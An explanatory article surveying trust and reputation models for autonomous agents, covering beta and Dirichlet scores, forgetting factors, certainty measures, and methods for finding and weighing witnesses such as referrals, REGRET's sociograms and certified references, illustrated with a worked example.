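# Reputation and trust models for autonomous agents: choosing witnesses, filtering opinions and what the surveys say

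## Why agents ask others whom to trust, and what can go wrong

Software agents use trust and reputation models to estimate how likely another agent is to do what it has agreed to do. An agent is a program that acts for a person or a company and has some freedom in how it does so. It can buy and sell, make bookings, search, route traffic, or hand parts of its work to other programs. A trust model takes in records of the agent's own past dealings and those reported by other agents, and returns a number or a ranking that the agent uses to pick a partner. Computer scientists have worked on such models since the early 1990s.

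These models are best suited to open multi-agent systems. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) considers peer-to-peer networks, web services and online commerce. The agents in such a system have different owners, so it is safest to assume that each agent serves its own owner's interests. Agents can join and leave freely, and they offer the same service at different speeds and quality. No agent has the bandwidth or computing power to find out everything about the others before it acts. The paper gives the example of a seller that ships poor goods, leaves once it is paid, and later rejoins with a clean record, which researchers call whitewashing.

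Good rules reduce the need for trust. In an English auction, the bidders call out their bids in public, so the auctioneer cannot tamper with them. But the same rules give a bidder no reason to disclose what the goods are worth to it, and Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that agents have to judge one another where the rules give no guarantee. Cryptography does not remove this need either. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, explains that authentication and access rights protect a service from malicious users, but users need trust to protect them from malicious services. A valid certificate establishes who a provider is, not whether it will serve its customers well.

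Agents that run on language models have revived the problem of deciding whom to trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, hire an agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with. Hiring an unfamiliar agent is riskiest when the result is hard to check, as with open-ended research. The older trust models may not work for these agents without changes. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), which deals with telecom networks, argues that those models assume a single uniform platform containing all the trust data, and that they offer no standard way to query that data across vendors.

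### The parties

Suppose agent A, the truster, is deciding whether to hire agent B, the trustee. A's record of its own dealings with B is its direct evidence. A third agent that has dealt with B and tells A about it is a witness, and what it tells A is its testimony. (Some papers call the witness an "adviser" or "recommender", and the testimony an "opinion" or "rating".) A uses this evidence and testimony to form a trust score for B, which is A's estimate of how likely B is to perform well. B's reputation is an estimate based on the testimonies of many agents. Some papers define these terms differently. Ramchurn and colleagues, for example, reserve "trust" for what an agent concludes from direct dealings and "reputation" for what it gathers from others, though they say they separate the two only to make the models easier to study.

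Credibility is how far A believes a given witness, which is separate from how well the witness does its own job. A good courier may slander its rivals while a bad one reports on them honestly, so a model that uses one number for both credibility and job performance will believe the good courier over the honest one.

### Trust as a probability

Most accounts trace computational trust to Marsh's (1994) doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*. Marsh criticised designers of artificial agents for assuming that agents would be trustworthy. That assumption works in a laboratory, where the same people write all the agents, but Marsh thought it would fail outside, where some agents would be malicious. Marsh therefore set out to give agents a formula for reasoning about trust themselves.

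The definition of trust that Yu calls the best accepted in the field comes from Gambetta (2000), in *Trust*, a collection of essays first published in 1988. As Marsh quotes it, trust is "a particular level of the subjective probability" that one agent assigns to someone else carrying out a certain action. The agent makes this assessment before it can observe the action, which it may never be able to do, and in a context where the action "affects his own action".

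The probability in this definition is subjective, so two trusters with different evidence can assign B different probabilities without either being wrong. It also applies to a particular action. Marsh, for example, would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. A would not need trust if it could see the outcome in advance, and its view of B would make no practical difference if none of its actions depended on what B does.

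Gambetta's definition of trust ignores motive, so it makes no difference whether B fails through incompetence or because it cheats. This suits a truster who only wants the job done, but it works less well when the truster must also decide whether to believe B about other agents, since an incompetent agent can still be a truthful witness. Ramchurn and colleagues instead define trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word even though it could gain by breaking it.

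Gambetta's trust runs from 0 to 1, and Marsh's from −1 up to, but not including, +1. Zero means no trust, perhaps only because the two agents have never met. A value of −1 means complete distrust, and an agent needs experience of the other to get there. Marsh leaves out +1 on the ground that blind trust no longer considers the evidence and so is not trust at all. For an agent x that is thinking of cooperating with y in a situation α, the thesis gives

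T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y)

where U is what x stands to gain (from −1 to +1), I is how much the situation matters to x (from 0 to 1), and T̂ is x's general trust in y, which x estimates from earlier situations. With a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a general trust of 0.5, x arrives at 0.2. It cooperates if that figure is above a cooperation threshold, which Marsh relates to matters such as risk and competence.

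Marsh points out that the formula can give a trust value of +1 when an agent expects the worst possible outcome from a partner it completely distrusts, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Marsh calls such behaviour Machiavellian and does not fully settle how to treat negative values. The general approach is sounder than the formula itself. An agent keeps a trust value for each trustee and each kind of task, revises it with experience, and compares it with a threshold when it has to act.

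### From evidence to a decision

An agent that has dealt with B a hundred times can get by on memory. In a large open system A will meet most providers for the first time, or nearly so, and Ramchurn and colleagues cite work by Mui and others which found that a truster needs a minimum number of encounters before its measure of a trustee is reliable. There is a second reason to look beyond one's own record. A trustee that knows how A rates it can behave well towards A and badly towards everybody else, and only the others can tell A so. Hence a longer procedure:

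1. A records its own dealings. In the simplest case it keeps two counts for B, good and bad, from which it can compute a beta score (a probability estimate that allows for how few dealings lie behind it).
2. A looks for witnesses. If an agent it asks knows nothing of B, that agent may refer A to another one that does.
3. A collects testimonies. Counts are more useful to it than finished scores. "Eight good, two bad" tells A how much experience lies behind the report, which "0.8" does not, and Marsh concedes that the same trust value may mean different levels of trust to different agents.
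4. A filters the testimonies or weighs them. To filter is to throw out the ones that look false. To weigh is to keep them all but let the doubtful ones count for less. A can compare the testimonies with one another, or go back to what each witness told it before and see how that turned out.
5. A combines what is left with its direct evidence. It has to settle how much its own few dealings count against the many that others report.
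6. A chooses. It may take the provider with the highest score, or require a higher score when more is at stake, or decide to do the job itself.

A then adds the result of the new dealing to the record at step 1, and can also compare it with what each witness had led it to expect. Models differ mostly in how they handle the middle steps. Yu observes that most models need someone to set by hand the weight of each testimony and the balance between testimony and first-hand evidence. Settings that work well when witnesses are honest may work badly once some of them start to lie.

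### How testimony misleads

Unfair testimony is a report that misstates the witness's real experience, or that rests on standards the truster does not share. The crudest form is ballot stuffing, in which a witness reports good dealings that never took place, usually because it profits when the trustee gets more work. In bad-mouthing, a witness lies to damage a trustee's reputation, and it has at least two possible motives. Ramchurn and colleagues mention that an agent may discredit others to look more reliable itself. A satisfied customer may also bad-mouth a good provider that can take on only so much work, because each new customer makes the queue longer.

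Bad-mouthing can do longer-lasting harm than ballot stuffing. If ballot stuffing leads A to hire a bad provider, A suffers a loss but gains direct evidence against the praise. If bad-mouthing leads A to avoid a good provider, A gets no new evidence and may avoid that provider indefinitely. Gambetta observed, and Marsh repeats, that people who distrust someone will not run the experiment that could show their distrust to be unjustified.

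Collusion, in which several agents coordinate their false testimonies, is worse than the same number of separate lies because the false reports agree with one another. A truster that looks for agreement may then mistake the liars for honest witnesses. One party can also produce this effect alone by acting under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Early models offered little protection against collusion. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, Yu and Singh's model assumed that every witness was truthful, and REGRET, a well-known model by Sabater and Sierra, did not deal with strategic lying either. In simulations by Sen and co-workers, cooperative agents learned who the liars were and told each other, and over time colluders could no longer exploit them. However, the liars still profited in the short run, and the defence failed when there were too few witnesses, because a cooperative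 agent was then more likely to meet a liar that no witness had met before.

An honest witness can also mislead. In an example from Ramchurn and colleagues, one customer may call a travel agent "good" for its low prices and another for its well-chosen seats. To address this, REGRET splits a rating into parts, so that a witness can give −0.5 for the delivery date and +1 for the price of the same goods. Without a method like this, A cannot tell a witness with different tastes from a liar. The distinction matters because a witness that is always stricter than A is still informative once A has learned to allow for the strictness.

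Witnesses may also withhold their experience. Many models assume that agents share it for free, which Ramchurn and colleagues consider a strong assumption. On eBay, where the overall rating was a sum of +1s and −1s, a buyer who kept quiet about a bad experience left the total too high, even though every rating in it was honest.

Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose one agent has had ten dealings with B and describes them to a second agent, which has had none. A asks both. If the second agent passes on what it heard as its own experience, A counts twenty dealings when only ten took place. Longer chains make this worse, and A's own record can come back to it through two or three intermediaries and look like independent support. Even if every report is accurate, A becomes overconfident, and anything unrepresentative about the original ten dealings counts twice. Comparing the reports does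 not expose the error, because a copy agrees perfectly with its source. A needs to know where each report came from, which a pair of counts does not show.

### A small example

A small set of numbers is enough to show most of these difficulties. Truster A has had two dealings with provider B, both good. Five witnesses answer when A asks about B:

| Source | Good dealings with B | Bad dealings with B | Honest? |
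|---|---|---|---|
| A's own record | 2 | 0 | yes |
| W1 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| W2 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| W3 | 7 | 3 | yes |
| W4 | 0 | 10 | no |
| W5 | 1 | 9 | no |

For simplicity, the example treats every dealing as either good or bad, with no category for a parcel that arrives intact but a day late. It also assumes that all the witnesses mean the same thing by "good" and that no dealing appears in two reports. The last column is for the reader only, and A cannot see it. A has reports from three witnesses that describe a decent provider and two that describe a terrible one, and it would have the same reports if B were terrible and W1, W2 and W3 were stuffing the ballot. A's own dealings favour B, but there are only two of them. If A simply pools everything, including its own record, B seems about as likely to deal badly as well.

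## Turning an agent's own experience into a trust score

A's record of two good dealings with B is weak evidence that B never fails. Yet the obvious score, B's good dealings divided by all its dealings, would be 2/2, or 1, which is the blind trust Marsh ruled out. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) avoids this by treating B's reliability as an unknown number and calculating how plausible each possible value is, given the record.

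### The beta score

Let p be the probability that a dealing with B goes well. Before it has any evidence, A treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If dealings are independent, the chance of r good and s bad outcomes is proportional to p^r (1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance. Because the prior is uniform, the result is also proportional to p^r (1 − p)^s, and scaling it to an area of 1 gives the beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1.

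The score is the mean of that distribution. The area under p^r (1 − p)^s is r! s! / (r + s + 1)!. To get the mean, A takes the same expression with r + 1 in place of r and divides it by the original. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added 1s have the same effect as starting A's record with one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one. Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, trace them to Laplace's rule of succession and defend them by arguing that a single good outcome should not convince anyone that a bad one will never come.

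A provider with no record scores 1/2. A's own two dealings give B (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4. If A pools its record with all five testimonies, it has 27 good dealings and 25 bad, and B's score drops to 28/54, about 0.52. The pooled curve is also much narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.19 for A's own record. So the lies of W4 and W5 have pulled the score down while making it look more precise. (Some filters for dishonest testimony use the tails of these curves to pick out reports that do not fit.)

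The counts need not be whole numbers. A can record a partly satisfactory dealing as half good and half bad, or give a large contract more weight than a small one. Weighting by value makes it harder to build a reputation on small deals and then use it to cheat on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other.

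### Forgetting old dealings

The beta score counts a dealing from three years ago as heavily as yesterday's, which makes sense only if B never changes. Jøsang and Ismail therefore shrink the old counts whenever a new outcome arrives, using a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

new r = λ × old r + latest good outcome

new s = λ × old s + latest bad outcome

With λ = 1, A forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it remembers only the last dealing. One test sequence has 25 good dealings followed by 25 bad ones. With λ = 1, the provider still scores 0.5 at the end because the good and bad counts are equal. With λ = 0.9, its score falls below 0.5 at the seventh bad dealing.

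A gains this speed but loses precision, because the remembered evidence never exceeds 1/(1 − λ) dealings, however long the two agents work together. When λ = 0.9, the limit is ten dealings, so a provider that never fails cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92. When λ = 0, it cannot score above 2/3. For a provider that succeeds four times in five, the standard deviation settles at about 0.12 when λ = 0.9, and more dealings do not reduce it. Forgetting also gives a provider that cheats a reason to wait until its bad record has faded.

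*Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) ages the record with each time period rather than with each new dealing, so an idle provider's score moves back towards that of a newcomer. If the record aged only with new dealings, an idle provider would keep its score indefinitely.

To choose λ well, A would have to know how fast B changes. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, instead adjust the factor as evidence arrives. Each time new outcomes come in, the truster checks how well the old record predicted them, and keeps more of the past if it predicted well. Wang, Hang and Singh tested this method on the feedback of five Amazon sellers with 60 to 452 ratings each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.34 for the self-adjusting method and 0.35 for the best fixed factor, 0.82. Both errors are large and the gain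 is tiny, but nobody could have known beforehand that 0.82 would be the best fixed factor. In the paper's simulations, no method could predict a provider that alternated between two good periods and two bad ones.

### Grades and kinds of quality

A parcel that arrives intact but a day late fits badly into two counts. Entering it as half good and half bad makes a provider that is always slightly late look the same as one that is perfect half the time and useless the other half. Jøsang and Haller replace the beta distribution with its generalisation to more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution. A keeps one count R(i) for each of k grades, and the probability that the next dealing earns grade i is

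S(i) = (R(i) + C × a(i)) / (C + total number of ratings)

The base rate a(i) is the share of dealings that A expects to earn grade i before it has any evidence. By default it is 1/k for every grade. C is the number of imaginary dealings the base rate counts as, usually 2. With two grades, the formula reduces to the beta score.

Giving every grade one imaginary dealing, so that C = k, produces absurd estimates when there are many grades. With 100 grades, a provider that had earned the same grade 100 times in a row would be given only about an even chance of earning it again.

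Suppose one provider has five ratings at the bottom of a five-grade scale and five at the top, while another has ten in the middle. The first has a probability of 0.45 for each extreme grade, and the second has 0.87 for the middle grade. If A averages the grades into one number, both providers get 0.5. A truster that can accept mediocre work but not very bad work should keep the whole distribution.

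Grades still measure only one aspect of performance. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) describes a model by Griffiths that keeps four scores for each trustee: how likely it is to produce a result at all, stay within budget, meet the deadline, and deliver the expected quality. Each truster averages these scores, weighted by its own preferences. Say B scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. A truster in a hurry, with weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, rates B at 0.57. One that cares mostly about getting a sound result, with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, rates it at 0.77. Because a high budget score can make up for a low deadline score in an average, a truster whose deadline is absolute would do better to set a minimum for the deadline score.

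### How certain the score is

Yu and colleagues compare two trusters dealing with the same provider. One has had two dealings, both good, which gives a beta score of 0.75. The other has had 100 dealings, 50 of them good, which gives a score of 0.5. It is not obvious which truster knows more, since the second has far more evidence but that evidence is evenly split.

Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, answer this with a measure of certainty. With no evidence, the curve over p is flat at height 1. Evidence raises it in some places and lowers it in others, and certainty is the area that has moved:

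c(r, s) = ½ ∫₀¹ | f(x) − 1 | dx, where f(x) = x^r (1 − x)^s / ∫₀¹ y^r (1 − y)^s dy

The ½ is there because any rise in the curve in one place is matched by an equal fall elsewhere, and the integral counts both. Certainty runs from 0 for a flat curve towards 1 for a very narrow spike. Wang and Singh illustrate certainty with a bin of ten balls, each black or white. If A knows that at least four are white and at least two are black, it knows the colour of six of the ten, so its certainty about the share of white balls is 0.6.

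The formula gives about 0.38 for two good dealings out of two, and about 0.76 for 50 out of 100. The paper prints 0.70 for the second case, which does not fit its own definition. The second truster therefore knows more about its provider, but it has learned that only about half of the provider's dealings go well.

For a given mix of good and bad outcomes, certainty rises with the amount of evidence, and for a given amount of evidence, it falls as the mix becomes more even. Four dealings with the same outcome give a certainty of 0.54, a three-to-one split gives 0.35, and an even split gives 0.29. An earlier measure by Jøsang depends only on the number of dealings and gives 0.80 in all three cases. Under Wang and Singh's measure, a new dealing can make A less certain. If B treats A well twice and then fails, A's certainty drops from 0.38 to 0.27. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Evidence-Based Trust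 in Distributed Agent Systems*, extends the measure to outcomes with more than two values.

A can now distinguish a provider it distrusts from one it does not know, which it could not do from a single score near the middle of the scale. But certainty measures only how precisely the counts determine the estimate, and assumes those counts are accurate. A's certainty about the pooled evidence is about 0.69, far higher than for its own two dealings, even though liars reported 20 of the 52 pooled dealings.

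### One score for each kind of task

A trust score earned at one kind of task may be a poor predictor of performance at another. Yu and colleagues give the example of a trustee that repairs computers and sells T-shirts, and report that models usually record each outcome by type of task.

Language models show how much this can matter. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, had three small open models answer the same 2,963 questions:

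| Model | School mathematics | Reading comprehension | Programming | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.0% | 12.8% | 25.9% | 40.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 61.9% | 83.7% | 8.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.0% | 50.9% | 17.7% | 46.9% |

A truster that keeps one score per model would pick Phi-4-mini for every question and be right 52% of the time, although Phi-4-mini is the worst of the three at both mathematics and programming. Choosing the best model for each kind of question would raise its accuracy to 64%.

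It is hard to say how narrow a "kind of task" should be. A broad category can hide large differences in performance. On a separate benchmark of language understanding, Phi-4-mini got 93% of the questions right in one part and 5% in another. But narrower categories leave fewer dealings in each. If A's two good dealings with B were for different kinds of work, A has only one in each category, and its single score of 3/4 for B becomes two scores of 2/3.

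Σ-Mem, the system that Feng and colleagues built, avoids fixed headings. A central model turns each question into a direction φ, a list of numbers of length 1, so that similar questions point in similar directions. For every other model (they call these "peers") the system keeps a matrix M, which starts at zero. Once it learns whether the peer answered correctly, it updates the matrix:

new M = γ × old M + η × (+1 if correct, −1 if wrong) × φφᵀ

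Here γ is a forgetting factor and η sets the size of each step. For a new question the peer's score is φᵀMφ, which expands to a sum over all past questions. Each right answer adds to the score and each wrong one subtracts from it, with less weight given to questions that are old or unlike the new one. If all questions were alike, the score would be proportional to r − s with forgetting. Such a difference favours peers that have had more work, since 60 right and 40 wrong counts for as much as 20 right and none wrong. This is harmless in Feng and colleagues' tests, where every peer answers every question, but it would do harm in a market where A hires one provider at a time.

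A second matrix records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, because agreement between two peers that tend to make the same mistakes is weak evidence that their answer is correct. The system can use its records to send a question directly to the peer with the highest score, or to weight the peers' votes. It can also feed a peer's record into the central model's internal activations while that model judges the peer's answer.

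Feng and colleagues tested the third method on 2,685 questions, with five Qwen models in the central role. To simulate a change in which peer is reliable, they swapped the best peer's correct answers with a weaker peer's wrong ones in a set share of the cases where a swap was possible. With 90% swapped, the smallest central model chose a correct answer 46% of the time without the memory and 71% with it. With 50% swapped, the memory made four of the five central models worse, because the record then held conflicting evidence about which peer was reliable.

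They also ran a plain beta score, with one record per peer and a forgetting factor of 0.9. With no swaps it reached 51%, against 64% to 73% for Σ-Mem. The forgetting factor must explain part of that gap, since always choosing Gemma would have scored 56%. With 90% swapped, one peer was best almost throughout, and the beta score reached 75%, ahead of Σ-Mem with three of the five central models. Task-specific records seem worth keeping when different agents are good at different things, and otherwise a pair of counts does about as well.

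The gains were smaller on six benchmarks outside the training subjects. Voting weighted by the memory got about 61% of 17,403 questions right, compared with 59% for a simple majority vote.

### Where the counts run out

With little data, the score depends heavily on the prior. The two imaginary dealings carry half the weight in A's score of 3/4 for B. If A knew that nine dealings in ten go well in this market, it could use Jøsang and Haller's formula with a base rate of 0.9, and the same two real dealings would give B a score of 0.95. With a base rate of 0.2, they would give 0.6. For the pooled evidence, a base rate of 0.9 moves the score only from 0.52 to 0.53.

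More dealings with B do not help if A misjudges how they went. Suppose B does sound work 80% of the time and A notices only half of the failures. A will see 90% good outcomes and become more certain of that wrong figure as the record grows. The problem is serious where checking an answer is as hard as producing it. Σ-Mem depends on someone marking every peer's answer after each question. When Feng and colleagues withheld some of the marks, accuracy fell, and the memory kept fading while the marks were missing.

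Other outcomes become clear only later. Yu and colleagues list immediate knowledge of the outcome among trust models' simplifying assumptions, but a software fault may take months to surface. If A counts the job as good until then, a careless provider keeps a high score despite its hidden faults. If A leaves unsettled jobs out, it may be unfair to a careful provider, because a missed delivery is obvious the same day while sound work takes time to confirm. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, a failure that A discovers ten dealings late and enters under its original date has only 35% of the weight of a fresh one. If A enters it as new, it counts in full against a provider that may since have improved.

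## Finding witnesses and deciding how many to ask

So far we have assumed that A already has its five witnesses. In an open system A has to find them, and asking each one takes time and messages. A can poll agents at random, follow referrals from agents it knows, or pick witnesses by their place in a network of relations. It can also wait for witnesses to volunteer, or let B supply them.

### Asking at random

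Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, worked out how many witnesses a truster should ask if it knows how many agents lie but not which ones. In their model, witnesses rate a provider only as "high" or "low". Honest witnesses say what they believe, and liars always say the opposite. The truster asks q agents drawn at random and goes with the majority, so it can rely on the answer if more than half of them are honest.

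Suppose l of the N agents lie, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) ways to draw i honest agents and q − i liars. Adding up the draws with an honest majority and dividing by the number of all possible draws gives

P(honest majority) = Σ C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) / C(N, q), summed over every i greater than q/2

A asks the smallest number q for which this reaches a guarantee threshold g. With 40 agents of whom 10 lie, the chances are:

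| Witnesses asked | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an honest majority | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.948 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

For g = 0.95, A needs nine witnesses, because seven fall just short. Eight do worse than seven because a four-four tie is not a majority. Population size hardly matters here. Nine witnesses would still be enough in a population of a million if a quarter of the agents lied. The number needed rises sharply with the share of liars. If 16 of the 40 lie, A needs 25 witnesses, and in a very large population with the same 40% of liars it needs more than 60.

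In the running example, suppose A knew that two of its five witnesses were lying. Three witnesses drawn at random would give it an honest majority only 70% of the time, so it would have to ask all five. The vote would then go three to two in B's favour, a clearer answer than the 0.52 A got by pooling the counts. Voting also limits each liar's influence, because W4's ten invented failures count as one vote, the same as W3's seven good dealings and three bad ones.

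Sen and Sajja tested the rule on 40 agents with 100 tasks to hand out. Good providers performed at 0.8 on average and bad ones at 0.2, and 20 other agents observed each result with slight noise. With g = 0.95, average performance held up until about 16 of the 40 agents were lying, then fell. Sen and Sajja attribute the fall to the formula requiring more witnesses than there are agents. That cannot be right, because the formula requires 25 witnesses at that point, and polling everyone guarantees an honest majority as long as liars are in the minority.

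A more likely cause is that honest witnesses make mistakes, which the formula ignores. A sample of 25 from this population contains about 15 honest agents and 10 liars. If three of the honest agents are wrong about a provider, the vote gives the wrong result.

The rule also depends on A knowing how many agents lie. If A believes that 5 of the 40 agents lie when 10 actually do, it asks three witnesses and expects an honest majority 96% of the time, but gets one only 85% of the time. In the simulations, performance got worse as the truster's estimate fell to 80% and then 50% of the true number. A Sybil attack has the same effect on a larger scale. If each of the ten liars adds two false identities, half of the 60 apparent agents are liars, and A has at most an even chance of an honest majority, however many witnesses it asks.

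The rule needs no history, so a newcomer can use it immediately. But the agents it selects must know something about the provider. When Sen and Sajja cut the number of agents that saw each result from 20 to 10 and then to 4, performance dropped. In a large market, most agents will never have dealt with the provider, so a random poll will mostly reach agents with nothing to report.

### Following referrals

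Referrals let A search for witnesses instead of hoping to hit on them. Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, describe the search as follows:

1. A checks whether it knows B itself. If not, it asks its neighbours, a few acquaintances that it has chosen to consult.
2. An agent that has dealt with B replies with its testimony. One that has not can reply with the names of up to F other agents, where F is called the branching factor.
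3. A decides which of these agents to contact and asks them the same question.
4. A chain of referrals ends when it reaches a witness, when an agent has neither testimony nor names to offer, or when the chain reaches a set length, the depth limit.

Agent A contacts each agent directly, so it knows where each testimony came from, and it ignores referrals to agents it has already visited. Witnesses may report only their own dealings with B, which is meant to prevent double counting, but a witness can still present hearsay as experience.

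The search needs limits because the number of queries grows quickly with each step. If A starts with four neighbours and each agent names four others, six steps could take 5,460 queries. Yu and Singh also cite evidence that shorter chains give more accurate answers. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a trust model that uses a branching factor of 2 and a depth limit of 5, which cap the search at 62 queries. Each agent refers A to the acquaintances most likely to know B, which in the simulations were those located nearest to B.

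Yu and Singh ran their search on 100 agents, with a branching factor of four and a depth limit of six. The agents started in a ring, each with four neighbours, and from time to time they replaced neighbours with more useful acquaintances. A search found 10% of the agents that could have testified at the start, and 50% after 15,000 cycles. The starting ring probably explains much of the low initial figure, since six steps along it reach at most 24 agents. One agent sends a query in each cycle, so reaching 50% took about 150 queries per agent. A newcomer to a real market could not wait that long.

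After 5,000 cycles, going from one witness to six reduced the average error in the predicted rating only from 20% to 17%. In Sen and Sajja's example, by contrast, going from one witness to nine reduces the risk of having no honest majority from 25% to 3%.

The two results are compatible, because Yu and Singh's trusters faced much less lying. Only 10 of the 100 agents reversed their ratings. Another 20 exaggerated, but so mildly that a true rating of 0.5 became 0.55 or 0.44. With 10% liars, Sen and Sajja's formula gives a 90% chance that a single witness is honest and a 97% chance that most of three witnesses are, so adding a fourth or a sixth would help little.

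Yu and Singh's trusters had also learned by then which witnesses to discount. With the number of witnesses held constant, this learning reduced the error from 31% to about 17%. A truster that cannot tell liars from honest agents therefore has to ask many witnesses, but it can manage with a few once it has a good record of them.

Referrals give liars another way to deceive. The deceptive agents in these simulations gave false ratings but did not misuse their referrals. A cleverer liar would refer A only to its accomplices, so every referral chain through that liar would end in a false report. Yu and Singh's agents keep a separate score for how well each acquaintance refers, which should help once some bad referrals have been discovered.

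A truster can shorten the search by first asking agents it already favours. In *DISARM* (Kravari and Bassiliades, 2014), each agent keeps a white-list of preferred partners and a black-list of those to avoid, and looks for ratings among agents it knows and rates well. This is quick and uses little bandwidth. However, an agent can earn a place on the white-list by doing its job well and still give dishonest ratings, like the good courier that slanders its rivals. DISARM reduces this problem by including sincerity among the six criteria on which agents rate each other, but a high rating can still come mostly from the other five.

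### Choosing witnesses by their relations

Ten witnesses that talk to each other all day may have only one opinion between them. Sabater's doctoral thesis on REGRET therefore treats agents that deal with each other often as a single source and sends A to the best-placed agent in each group. A starts from a sociogram, a graph in which the nodes are agents and the links are relations such as trade. It keeps only the agents that have dealt with B, and then proceeds in four steps:

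1. It splits the graph into components, which are groups of agents connected to each other but not to anyone outside.
2. In each component it looks for cut-points, agents whose removal would break the component apart.
3. If a component has no cut-point, A takes the agent with the most links, called the central point. It can settle ties at random or by credibility.
4. A questions all the cut-points and central points, and nobody else.

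Sabater's worked example cuts ten agents down to three witnesses, two of them cut-points and one a central point.

In the running example, this method leaves out one of the two liars but also two of the three honest witnesses. Suppose W2 trades with both W1 and W3, which do not trade with each other, while W4 trades with W5. W2 is then a cut-point, so A asks it. W4 and W5 form a pair with no cut-point and one link each, so A picks one of them at random, say W4. W2 reports nine good dealings and one bad, and W4 reports ten bad ones. Together with A's own record, that makes 11 good and 11 bad, and B scores 0.5.

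The grouping works against colluders only if their links are visible. If twenty false identities trade with each other, they count as one group or a few cut-points, but if they never deal with each other, they form twenty separate components and A will question all of them.

With so few witnesses, A has to judge how far to believe each one. Ramchurn and colleagues reported that REGRET did not deal with strategic lying, but the version in the thesis has rules for doubting a witness. They use two relations, cooperation and competition, and ask how strongly each connects the witness to A and to B:

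| Relation of the witness | Credibility if the relation is weak | If moderate | If strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with A | high | very high | very high |
| Competes with A | moderate | low | very low |
| Cooperates with B | moderate | low | very low |
| Competes with B | moderate | low | very low |

A witness with no relation to either gets high credibility. The rules are fuzzy, so a relation can be partly moderate and partly strong, and the rules for both then apply to some degree. If A knows that W4 is a fierce competitor of B and that W2 has no ties to either of them, A will believe W2. As A builds up a record of how accurate a witness has been, REGRET relies more on that record and less on the rules.

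Sabater wrote the rules by hand from common sense, deliberately made most of them pessimistic, and suggested that agents might learn them instead. One weakness is that the rules depend on who the witness is and not on what it says. They give a rival's praise of B as little weight as its criticism, even though the criticism has an obvious motive and the praise goes against the rival's own interest.

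The bigger difficulty is getting the sociogram. Sociologists study a group from outside and build theirs from interviews and opinion polls. An agent has only its own limited view, and Sabater assumes that it has the graphs, which may be incomplete or wrong. In SuppWorld, the simulated supply chain that Sabater built to test trust models, agents could detect only trade relations themselves, so the experimenter had to supply cooperation and competition, the two relations that the credibility rules use. Huynh and colleagues object that most of REGRET is not readily usable without a way to build the network. Their own simulation had no network data, so they expected REGRET to do no better there than a model based on direct evidence alone.

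### References that the trustee carries

In *Certified reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006), B provides its own references, as a job applicant does, so A doesn't have to search for witnesses. After each interaction, B asks its partner for a digitally signed rating and keeps the best ones. When A asks about B's past work, B hands over these ratings, and A averages them, giving recent ones more weight. The signature lets A check who wrote a rating and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the rating was honest.

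Only A and B take part in the exchange, and each past partner has to give its rating only once, instead of answering every stranger who asks. FIRE includes certified references as one of its sources, and the simulations show how much time they save. The market had 100 providers, about half of them worth hiring, and a dealing could bring a customer anything from −10 to +10. One group of customers used their own experience and witnesses found through referrals. The other group used certified references as well:

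| Average gain per dealing | 1st dealing | 5th | 8th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience and witnesses | −0.50 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| The same plus certified references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.92 | 5.89 |

Customers relying only on their own experience needed more than 100 dealings to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than customers with references did after five. In separate runs, using references without any witness search took about a fifteenth of the computing time of the search. But every witness and referee in these simulations was honest, so the results measure speed but not resistance to lying.

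Huynh and colleagues expect a rational provider to show only its best ratings. In the running example, B could collect a reference for each of its 24 good dealings with W1, W2 and W3 and leave out the six bad ones. Its beta score would then be 25/26, or 0.96, although only 80% of those dealings succeeded. B would also leave out any ratings from W4 and W5, so bad-mouthing would not hurt it. Even a provider that fails four times in five would have ten good references after 50 dealings and score 0.92. Unless A knows how many dealings B has had in total, it can treat the references as evidence that B is able to succeed, but it can't tell from them how often B does.

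Referees have reasons to be generous. B sees what each partner writes, so a partner that gives a bad reference risks retaliation, and B may treat partners better in the hope of getting good references. However, Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that any customer of B's may see a reference, while a witness answers only a few agents and is less likely to be caught lying. The same agent may therefore be truthful in one role but not the other, so Huynh has the truster keep a separate credibility score for each.

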